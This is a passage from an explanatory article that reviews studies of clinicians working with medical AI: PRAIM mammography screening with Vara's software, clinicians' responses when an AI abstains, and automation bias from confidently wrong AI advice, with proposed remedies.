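A different mix of cases in the two groups could also explain the gap. An exam's group depended on which software the radiologist used to submit the report. A radiologist who opened a tagged exam in Vara's viewer and noticed something odd might well have switched to the old software for its better zoom, and any cancer would then have counted for the control group. The adjustment for reading behaviour doesn't apply to these raw counts, which are also so small that a gap of this size would arise by chance roughly one time in twenty.

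One result suggests that radiologists did not widely rubber-stamp the tagged exams. They sent about 5.2% of tagged exams in the AI group to a consensus conference, compared with about 5.1% of equivalent exams in the control group. They also recalled slightly more of the women, 1.2% compared with 1.1%. If they had accepted the tags without checking the exams, both rates should have been lower with AI.

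But this evidence is weaker than it looks. The 8,032 consensus referrals in the AI group led to only 20 cancer diagnoses, so almost all of them were false alarms. Radiologists could have missed another 16 cancers without visibly changing the referral rate. Most exams in the AI group also had one reader who didn't use the AI, so that reader may have made many of the referrals.

The task itself makes it hard to stay alert. In the example of 1,000 scans, a reviewer had to watch for one error in 20 readings. In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer for about every 7,700 tagged exams. At 39 seconds per exam, each of the two radiologists spent about 84 hours reading for every cancer found.

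Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the "normal" tag may "exploit automation bias" to reduce false positives, because radiologists who see the tag are less likely to recall a healthy woman. The same tendency would make radiologists less likely to recall a woman whose cancer the software had missed. The researchers mention the 20 cancers that radiologists found among tagged exams, but do not discuss the higher rate in the control group.

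The researchers also note that they collected the data while radiologists were still learning to use the system, and that the radiologists' behaviour might change as they get used to it. If automation complacency develops over years of correct tags, a study of the first months would understate it.

### What radiologists did with the alerts

Unlike the tag, the safety net shows the software's opinion only after the radiologist has committed to one. This keeps a false alert from swaying the radiologist's initial reading, a danger confirmed by experiments with wrong AI ratings.

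In the AI group, 3,959 exams scored above the upper threshold. An alert appeared for 2,233 of them, after a radiologist had judged the exam unsuspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, or 48%. These led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 142 of them invasive. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

This is the strongest evidence in PRAIM that the system helped patients. Even if the "normal" tag did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the alerts led them to 204. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, since every exam had a second reader, who might have sent some of them to consensus anyway.

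Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody knows yet how many of those women had cancer. Radiologists presumably rejected the less convincing alerts, so the proportion with cancer should be lower than the 19% among accepted ones. But even 5% would mean about 58 missed cancers. The researchers say the rejections may have spared women unnecessary tests or missed opportunities to find cancer early. In the simulation by Leibig and colleagues, radiologists accepted every alert.

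### Cancers found between screening rounds

To settle the question, researchers need to count *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening exam and before the next one is due. The PRAIM paper has no data on them. It counts only cancers found through the screening exam, so a woman whose cancer both the software and the radiologists missed looks the same in the data as a woman without cancer.

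A Norwegian study gives an idea of how many there might be. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran a later version of Vara on about a million exams that radiologists had read between 2004 and 2021 without AI. They tried several thresholds for "normal". PRAIM's software classified about 57% of exams as normal, which lies between two of them:

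| Share of exams classified as normal | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 of 5,977 (0.4%) | 342 of 1,812 (18.9%) |
| 70% | 107 of 5,977 (1.8%) | 625 of 1,812 (34.5%) |

The software rarely classified an exam as normal if radiologists had found cancer on it, but it classified between a fifth and a third of the exams that preceded an interval cancer as normal. If Germany is similar, the 45 cancers that PRAIM's radiologists found among exams it classified as normal are a small part of the true number.

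Some of these tumours were probably too small to see at screening, or had not yet formed, so it would be wrong to blame the software for every miss. Two radiologists working without AI had also cleared every one of these women, which suggests that software and radiologists miss many of the same cancers. A human check would then catch fewer of the software's confident errors than if the two made mistakes independently, however carefully the radiologist looks.

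An alert reader would probably still catch some of the software's errors. Of the 107 screen-detected cancers that it classified as normal at the 70% setting, 12 had looked at least moderately suspicious to both radiologists.

The Norwegian data also help interpret the rejected alerts. Among the 1% of exams that the software scored as most suspicious, 147 preceded an interval cancer. Radiologists had sent 51 of these to consensus on their own initiative, and had recalled 21 of the women for further tests that found nothing. So even when radiologists take a correct warning seriously, they may not find the cancer.

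Interval cancers also help to show whether the extra cancers found by screening were worth finding. A screening programme can raise its detection rate by finding growths that would never have harmed anyone, but useful extra diagnoses should lead to fewer interval cancers later. More than half of PRAIM's increase of one cancer per 1,000 women was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct and in some women never will. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be chance. In a randomised Swedish trial of a different AI, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

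Eisemann and colleagues planned to investigate interval cancers and rejected alerts after two to three years of follow-up. The last women in PRAIM had their exams in February 2023, but the team appears not to have published the results by early December 2026.

### If nobody had read the exams tagged normal

The PRAIM team also calculated what would have happened if radiologists had not read the exams that the software tagged as normal. The 20 cancers that radiologists found in those exams would have gone undetected, and the 1,905 recalls from those exams would not have happened.

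The increase in cancer detection over the control group falls only slightly, from 17.6% to 16.7%. The recall rate falls to 15% below the control group's, and the reading workload drops by 56.7%. On these figures, human review of the confident normals added very little. It took 95 recalls to find each cancer among the tagged exams, compared with about six among the rest. According to Inside Precision Medicine, PRAIM's lead investigator, Alexander Katalinic, took the simulations to mean that AI could replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only for exams tagged normal.

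This argument is circular in one respect, however, because the scenario measures the value of human review by what radiologists found when they already knew that the software had tagged the exam as normal. If the tag made them less attentive, they found fewer cancers than careful readers would have, and the scenario underestimates how many cancers would be missed without them. The control group's rate suggests a loss of about 36 cancers instead of 20. That is still small compared with the number of extra cancers found, so the conclusion may hold, but the calculation leaves out interval cancers.

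It also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams just as they did in PRAIM. But those exams would include about 14 cancers per 1,000 instead of six, and hardly any easy cases. That might keep radiologists more alert, or it might tire them and lead to more recalls.

In September 2026 Vara received European certification for a product that works much like this scenario. It can report clearly normal screening exams without a radiologist, and at least one radiologist still reads all the rest. Vara cites PRAIM as important evidence for the product, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that PRAIM tested a different mode, in which radiologists read every exam.

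The new product includes a monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment and daily performance. If the signals move outside set limits, the system returns the whole site to full radiologist reading. This could catch a drop in accuracy after a clinic changes its mammography machines, but it would not catch a single confident error on a day when everything else looks normal. In a separate post about the certification, Vara writes that it does not expect screening programmes to adopt the product immediately.

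## What clinicians do when told that the AI has abstained

Vara's software shows nothing when it is unsure, but a device can instead display a message that it has withheld a result. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, first posted in August 2025, Jabbour and colleagues tested how clinicians decide after reading such a message.

### The experiment

They chose acute respiratory failure, a serious shortness of breath that doctors often misdiagnose. It has three common causes, each with a standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics (drugs that drain excess fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none.

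The researchers wrote up 45 real patients from one American academic hospital, each with a history, a physical exam, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record, and their averaged ratings served as the correct diagnosis. A machine-learning model scored each patient from 0 to 100 for each of three causes, and 75% of these 135 predictions were right.

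The participants were 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all in hospital medicine. Each reviewed nine cases online, rating how likely each cause was and then deciding whether to give each of the three treatments.

The first three cases came without AI and provided a baseline. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of two groups. One group of 125 saw all the AI's scores. The other group of 134 saw only the reliable scores, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of each unreliable one.

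The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores were unreliable. They picked out 28 predictions, from 23 patients, on which the AI was right only about 10% of the time. Both groups saw the other 107 predictions, which were 91% accurate. Half of each clinician's AI cases came from the 23 patients. In a typical case with an abstention, the clinician saw scores for two diseases and the abstention message for the third.

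The main results cover only decisions about the 28 unreliable predictions:

| | No AI | Wrong AI shown | AI abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment:** accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| **Diagnosis:** accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False positives | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Without AI, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time in the cases where the software abstained, compared with 76% in the other 107. The software therefore tended to abstain on patients for whom clinicians were also less accurate.

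Wrong scores lowered clinicians' accuracy, as they had in an earlier experiment by much of the same team. Abstention recovered part of the loss in treatment accuracy and nearly all of the loss in diagnostic accuracy. Neither remaining gap to the baseline was statistically significant. On accuracy alone, abstention looks like a reasonable safeguard.

### Why the missed treatments remained

A falsely high score can lead a clinician to give unnecessary diuretics to a patient without heart failure, and a falsely low score can reassure a clinician whose patient has it. Hiding the score removes both influences, so one would expect both kinds of error to return to their baseline.

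When the AI abstained instead of showing a wrong score, unnecessary treatments fell from 55% back to 41%, but missed treatments stayed at 42%. Clinicians who got no score for a disease that was present left it untreated about as often as those who got a wrong score. Something about the abstention itself seems to have led them to withhold treatment, as the falsely reassuring score had.

Out of 100 patients who need a particular treatment, clinicians without AI would fail to give it to 31, and clinicians told that the AI had abstained would fail to give it to 42. One of the extra 11 might spend a night in hospital on antibiotics while fluid from heart failure keeps collecting in the lungs. Missing that treatment lowers accuracy by the same amount as giving someone a course of steroids they didn't need. But missed treatment, which abstention failed to prevent, will often be the worse error in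 acute respiratory failure.

The seven-point fall in treatment accuracy, if real, is large enough to matter. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, seven more percentage points of clinician error would cancel three-quarters of the benefit of handing over.

### Testing the explanations

Jabbour and colleagues suggest three explanations, which their design can't fully separate.

Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the disease was absent. The researchers had anticipated this and required clinicians in the abstention group to confirm, before continuing, that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Few of them can have misunderstood the message outright, but they could still have been swayed by it.

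The diagnosis figures fit this explanation well. Compared with the baseline, clinicians missed seven percentage points more of the diseases that were present and wrongly diagnosed seven points fewer of those that were absent, as would be expected if they had simply become more likely to answer "no". The treatment figures fit it less well, because missed treatments rose by 11 points while unnecessary ones did not fall.

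If clinicians did read an abstention as reassurance, they were mistaken, because it was, if anything, a reason to suspect the disease. About half of the 28 hidden diagnoses were present, whereas among the other patients in the researchers' data, 31% had pneumonia, 22% had heart failure and 8% had COPD.

Another possibility is that the displayed diagnoses drew clinicians' attention away from the hidden ones. A clinician who sees a score of 85 for pneumonia already has an explanation for the breathlessness and may not look hard for a second one. Psychologists call this availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. I expect it to do the most harm in patients with two diseases at once. A direct test would compare abstentions shown beside a high score with those shown beside two low scores.

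The remaining suggestion is that abstention made cases feel harder, which pushed clinicians into slow, deliberate reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues cite research in which doctors made more diagnostic errors when reasoning this way. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average difficulty rating was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with wrong scores and 1.27 with abstentions. The rating rose with abstentions, as predicted, but a tenth of a point is a small increase to explain 11 more missed treatments per hundred. It is also not obvious why harder cases would produce more misses but no more false alarms.

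### How firm the result is

The preregistered main outcome was diagnosis, and the rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 22% to 42% without AI and 31% to 53% with abstention.

The baseline is the weakest part of the design. The cases without AI always came first, so any difference between "no AI" and "AI abstaining" could also reflect when clinicians saw the cases. Missed treatments rose by almost the same amount in both groups, as would happen if clinicians had become tired or hasty after the third case. On the 107 reliable predictions, clinicians missed slightly fewer treatments in the later cases than in the first three, which counts against general fatigue, but in those later cases they had a mostly correct score to follow.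 The appendix also describes a problem with repeated cases at the start of the survey, which is where the baseline comes from.

The comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable because assignment to them was random. It supports a narrower conclusion, that hiding wrong scores reduced unnecessary treatments but did not reduce missed ones.

The study's conditions also limit how far its result applies to a ward. Clinicians took a median of about 20 minutes to finish all nine cases and the questionnaire, and they had no real patient, no colleague to ask and no further tests to order. The study counted a treatment as correct only if it matched the final diagnosis, so it marked doctors wrong for giving antibiotics as a precaution. Training was a short introduction, which used the example of finding cars and pedestrians in a photograph, and the one comprehension question.

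The abstention mechanism in Jabbour's experiment was also far better than a real one, because it had access to the correct answers. Even with these nearly ideal abstentions, clinicians missed more treatments than they had without AI. A real device can rely only on its own confidence, and abstaining on that basis can backfire, as it did in the intensive-care data of Lechuga López and colleagues.

### Does experience with such tools help?

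In an exploratory analysis, Jabbour and colleagues split the clinicians by whether they had used AI in their practice. The 78 who had missed 35% of needed treatments without AI, 38% when the AI gave wrong scores and 37% when it abstained. Among the 181 who had not, the figures were 30%, 43% and 43%. It seems that experienced users hardly changed their behaviour, and that nearly all of the increase in missed treatments came from clinicians who had not used AI in their practice.

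The evidence for this is weak, though it would be good news for manufacturers if true, because newcomers can be trained. The survey question asked about "a clinical decision support tool", a term that also covers simple software such as drug-interaction alerts. The experienced group was older and included more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so something other than experience with AI may explain the difference. The study had too few participants to test subgroup differences. The difference also mostly disappears for diagnosis, where abstention raised misses from 40% to 45% in the experienced group and from 39% to 47% in the other.

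### A wildlife task in which abstention helped

An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants to decide whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Many pictures are empty because wind and heat often trigger these cameras. When there is an animal, it can be tiny and far away.

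Every participant judged 80 photographs that an AI had handed over because it was unsure. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI's best guess was right on exactly half. For 20 photographs the participant saw no message, for 20 they read that the AI had deferred, for 20 they saw its guess, and for 20 they saw both.

Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred. Showing the AI's guess lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. People and the AI tended to fail on the same photographs, and participants were most easily swayed when they were unsure, so they were most open to the AI's guess where it was likely to be wrong. On photographs the AI had misjudged, seeing the guess alone cut their accuracy to 41.9%, well below the 50% expected by chance.

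Both studies found that showing people a doubtful output can hurt. Their results seem to conflict on whether announcing an abstention helps, but the studies made different comparisons. Bondi and colleagues compared an announced abstention with an unannounced one, in a task that participants knew involved an AI. Jabbour and colleagues compared an announced abstention with having no AI at all. Both results could be true if an unannounced abstention is worse than an announced one and both are worse than having no AI.

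The tasks also differ in how many questions people have to answer. In the wildlife task there is one question per photograph, so when the AI abstains, no other AI answer competes for attention. For a breathless patient there are three, and the clinician may see the AI's answers to some of them when it abstains on the others. If clinicians missed treatments because those answers drew their attention away from the questions the AI left open, the same could not have happened in the wildlife task.

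The effect of extra effort may also depend on the task. Bondi and colleagues think the message led participants to expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder, which is nearly the opposite of what Jabbour and colleagues suggest about clinicians. Someone who looks longer at a photograph can spot a distant gazelle, but a clinician who rereads a one-page case finds no new facts and has more time to talk themselves out of a diagnosis. This explanation is speculative because neither study measured how long people spent on cases where the AI abstained.

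Expertise is a less convincing explanation. Two specialists who had worked with the Serengeti images took the same survey, and both also did better when they knew the AI had deferred, but two people are too few to settle the matter. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other datasets or kinds of user.

### Changing the message and the training

A clinician who reads "The model defers to you" learns who has to decide, but not why the score is missing or whether the disease is still possible. A manufacturer could instead write, "No estimate for heart failure. Heart failure remains possible and needs your assessment." Better still, the message could include how often the disease was present in past cases without an estimate. Nobody appears to have repeated Jabbour's experiment with a different message, so it is unknown whether these changes would reduce missed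 diagnoses.

Users may not take the message as intended even when the system gives a reason. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an assistant for research on development policy that briefly explains why its evidence is insufficient and points the user to a next step. Some users valued this as honesty, but others saw it as a limitation of the system rather than the caution its designers had meant to convey.

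*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for telling clinicians how common a disease is among the handed-over cases. It first shows that handover can produce a very unbalanced mix of cases. In one set of chest X-rays, 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When three methods each handed over 10% of the X-rays, they passed on between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. At a prevalence of 3%, roughly one in seven handed-over X-rays would show a collapsed lung.

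In one experiment, 226 members of the public sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "not smooth", to test how an uneven mix affects people's judgements. Participants recognised 62% of the smooth galaxies when these made up 90% of the pictures, 72% when the mix was even, and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare. After a long run of identical answers, participants seem to have doubted that the run could continue and wrongly switched to the other answer.

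This can't explain Jabbour's result, because each clinician met only a few abstentions. But a radiologist who reads handed-over scans all day could face such a pile. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning users that the mix may be uneven, but they did not test the warning.

Training could go further than a comprehension question. Participants in the wildlife study practised on ten photographs with explanations, including one that the AI had got wrong. Clinicians could similarly practise on cases where the AI abstained and the disease was present, and then learn the diagnosis. Participants in Jabbour's experiment knew what an abstention meant in principle, but they never learned the diagnoses of the patients on whom the AI had abstained.

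### Changing what the clinician sees

A more drastic change would be to withhold every score for a patient whenever the device is unsure about one of them. That would remove the crowding out, if it exists, but clinicians would also lose the reliable scores. In Jabbour's experiment, the reliable scores raised treatment accuracy on the other 107 predictions from 76% to 83% in the abstention group.

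Alternatively, the device could delay its output. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes earlier work by Ma and colleagues on a system that estimates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right on each case. When the person is more likely to be right, the system either shows only the AI's explanation or reveals the recommendation after the person has decided alone, much as Vara's safety net does. In a large experiment by Noti and Chen on the risks posed by defendants awaiting trial, people made better predictions when they saw an algorithm's score only in cases where it was likely to improve on their first estimate.

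For respiratory failure, the clinician could commit to a view on all three diseases before seeing any score. The disease whose score is hidden would then get the same initial attention as the others. This takes longer, and on a busy ward clinicians might start clicking through the first step.

Some researchers would rather give the clinician more information at handover. In a pilot study in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024), every participant judged handed-over cases more accurately with guidance from a language model than without it, and the guidance helped them reach the right answer even when the model's own prediction was wrong. Bondi and colleagues found the opposite. Whether a doubtful output helps probably depends on how often it is right and on whether it includes enough information for people to notice when it is wrong, which a bare "no animal present" does not.

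*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes a system that can decide a case alone, hand it to a clinician with the AI's guidance, or hand it over without guidance, depending on which is likely to work best for that kind of case. Such a system has to predict how clinicians will respond to guidance, so its developers need records of clinicians working both with and without guidance. LaRocco and colleagues asked prescribers what they would like to see at a handover, but their answers can't replace those records.

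### What abstention does to the advice that remains

An abstention can also change how people treat the device's other outputs. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 455 people eight personal-finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available." on two randomly chosen ones, after being told that the AI was designed to advise selectively. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice.

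Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 53% of recommendations led to a switch when the AI sometimes abstained, compared with 38% when it always advised. These self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding when the AI sometimes abstained. Among everyone else, abstention lowered the switch rate from 73% to 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts who received constant advice tired of it and accepted less and less over the session. Abstention mostly prevented this decline rather than making experts more receptive to the AI.

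If doctors respond like these self-rated experts, a device's abstaining on doubtful cases will make them more willing to follow its advice on the rest. That did no harm in this experiment because all the advice was sound. But a medical device will sometimes give wrong advice with high confidence, and a clinician who has come to trust it because it abstains when unsure may be less likely to object.

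## When the AI is confident and wrong

Handing over doubtful cases does not catch a device's confident errors, such as the 40 in the earlier example of 1,000 scans. These look the same on screen as the 760 correct readings, with no warning message, and any confidence figure displayed is reassuring. Only a reviewer who looks at the case and disagrees can stop such an error before it reaches the patient.

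Reviewers can follow wrong advice, which psychologists call a *commission error*. For example, a radiologist who thinks a scan is normal may change the report because the AI has marked a tumour. Reviewers can also miss something the AI did not flag, which is called an *omission error*, as when a radiologist overlooks a faint tumour on an unmarked scan. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) explains both terms. Experience, and perhaps some of the remedies, may work better against one type of error than the other.

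### Following wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

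| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

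The experiment had no unaided readings, so the table compares good advice with bad advice, and part of the gap may come from good advice improving the readings. A wrong rating also doesn't always lead to wrong care. For example, women rated BI-RADS 1 or 2 all return to routine screening.

The bigger difficulty is that 30% of the suggestions were wrong, far more than one would expect from the confident outputs of a good device. If inexperienced radiologists read 1,000 mammograms with 300 wrong suggestions, they would give about 180 more wrong ratings than if all the advice had been right, compared with about six more if ten suggestions were wrong.

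Radiologists who almost never see the system fail might trust it more than Dratsch's participants did, and so follow its errors more often. But if they followed all ten wrong suggestions, the number would rise only from six to about eight. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong output can override a radiologist's judgment, but it can't show how many patients this affects, which depends mostly on how often the device is wrong.

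An earlier experiment by the team behind the abstention study did measure clinicians' accuracy without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each clinician diagnosed two patients alone, then three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with the standard model and fell by 11.3 with the biased one. On these figures, the AI would lower overall accuracy if more than about one patient in five received biased predictions.

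Clinicians may follow bad advice from an AI even when they have training in AI and don't have to consult it. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. One group got unaltered recommendations, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

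Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average loss. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some in the flawed-advice group may never have seen the errors.

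Some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to a second opinion. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians received advice written by people but sometimes labelled as AI. Inaccurate advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether or not it carried the AI label.

### Missing what the AI did not flag

Omission errors are harder to study because the AI contributes to them by not marking something. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured them using a commercial AI product and ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed the same 60 mammograms twice, first without AI and six weeks later with it, while a camera tracked their eyes.

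The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Without AI, the experienced readers found a median of 71% of them, about ten. With AI, they found 39%, or five to six.

Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers think readers searched less when the AI had not marked the right spot. On these exams, the readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without. This drop of about 6% seems too small to account for nearly half of the detections. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour, been unsure, and taken the missing mark to mean there was no cancer.

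The readers handled false marks much better. On 14 normal exams that the AI had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report by AuntMinnie, shows one such exam, on which the AI had marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read without AI, but only two did when they saw the marks, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

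Another possible explanation for both results is that readers became more reluctant to recall anyone. They recalled fewer women with AI whether or not the women had cancer, and the AI round always came second. The eye-tracking data count against this, because the readers' gaze changed only on exams where the AI was wrong. But the study was a small pilot with one product, which the readers had little experience using, and two-thirds of the exams showed cancer.

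If the finding is right, it strengthens the suspicion that Vara's "normal" tag led radiologists in PRAIM to overlook some cancers. It also matters for how manufacturers set their thresholds. Taib and colleagues advise them to prioritize reducing missed cancers over reducing false marks, since readers can dismiss a false mark. But readings with more marks took longer, with a median of 25 seconds for no marks and 34 seconds for four or more.

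Experience seems to protect readers more against an AI's false findings than against its missed ones. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested false findings in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, a study of brain scans for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels). When the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of readings rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Taib's readers were also experienced, but they missed many more of the cancers that the AI had not marked.

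Older research on computer-aided detection, the prompting software that preceded today's AI, shows a similar pattern. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues in which prompts raised the share of cancers found by the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered it by 14.5 points for the six best. Unlike a false mark, a missing mark gives an expert no particular spot to check. The best readers also have the most correct findings to lose. But the pattern isn't universal. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), a study of tissue slides, found that AI led pathologists to miss carcinomas and that young pathologists were the most vulnerable.

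### When clinicians overruled the AI

Doctors did much better in a simulated intensive care unit. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 physicians treat six mannequin patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physician chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and decided whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry it out. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

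The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure was 92% when counting those who asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have led to the same result. For one of the unsafe recommendations, a researcher playing the bedside nurse then tried up to three times to talk the physician into accepting it. Only two physicians gave in, both junior.

The errors in the experiment were easier to catch than most confident errors would be. The unsafe doses were extreme, and a physician who has just chosen a dose will notice one that is very different. Physicians might have missed a dose that was wrong but plausible. The researchers had also told the physicians that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients, and asked them directly whether they would stop it.

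The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, physicians who behaved this way would stop about 35 safe ones for every unsafe one. Their own doses may have been just as good, but a hospital would gain little from an AI if doctors overruled its sound advice this often.

Other studies found that clinicians gained from AI overall. In a reading experiment by Gommers and colleagues, described in a press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, 12 radiologists were more accurate with AI on mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 92 physicians, those who could use GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about how to manage patients. A week after the Taib study appeared, the same journal published one in which AI raised the cancer detection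 rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

These results don't contradict the experiments with wrong advice. Average accuracy can improve while accuracy falls on the few cases where the AI is wrong, as it did in Jabbour's 2023 experiment. A manufacturer that reports only the average doesn't show how accurate reviewers are on the cases they are there to catch.

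### Remedies and their evidence

**Deciding before seeing the output.** A radiologist who has to record an opinion first will have searched the whole image before the AI can influence the search. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of X-ray reading, participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 for students). Festor's physicians also decided first. These losses are small compared with those in Dratsch's experiment, but neither study had a group that saw the AI's output first, so it is unclear how much the order contributed.

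Withholding the AI's result until the radiologist has formed an opinion is the most promising remedy for omission errors, but it conflicts with many hospitals' reason for buying these devices, which is to save reading time. Vara's safety net can appear after the radiologist's opinion because it concerns few exams. A "normal" tag that appeared only after a full reading would save no reading time.

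Cobbaert mentioned radiology research suggesting that showing radiologists several possible answers keeps them thinking. But a list helps only if it includes the right answer. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, a Japanese trial with 22 physicians, the AI listed ten possible diagnoses for each of 16 cases, and in eight cases the list didn't include the confirmed diagnosis. A long list without the right answer may even look more thorough than a single wrong answer.

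Dratsch recommended displaying the probability of each output, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*. This could make clinicians more careful with doubtful outputs, but it would make confident errors more persuasive, because they would be shown with a high probability.

A confidence figure from a source other than the AI itself could be more useful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In their study, 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval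 1.4 to 13.9).

That is the best evidence for any of the remedies, because the researchers assigned the cues at random and the advice contained serious errors. But the trial may overstate how much such a traffic light would help in practice. The researchers planted the errors, so the models that did the rating were not particularly likely to make the same ones. When an AI makes a mistake of its own, for example because a rare disease looks like a common one, other models may make the same mistake and the light will be green. The trial also tested both cues together, so it's unclear which of them worked.

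In Jabbour's 2023 experiment, about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an image explaining each prediction by highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind it. These explanations should have exposed a biased model. For example, the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes some that pointed to bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Yet clinicians' accuracy with the biased model still fell by 9.1 percentage points with explanations, compared with 11.3 without them, and the difference could be due to chance.

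Festor's eye-tracking data suggest one reason. Physicians looked more at the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at the explanations on it. They didn't look back at the patient's chart or monitor either. They seem to have rejected the doses because the doses looked wrong, without investigating why.

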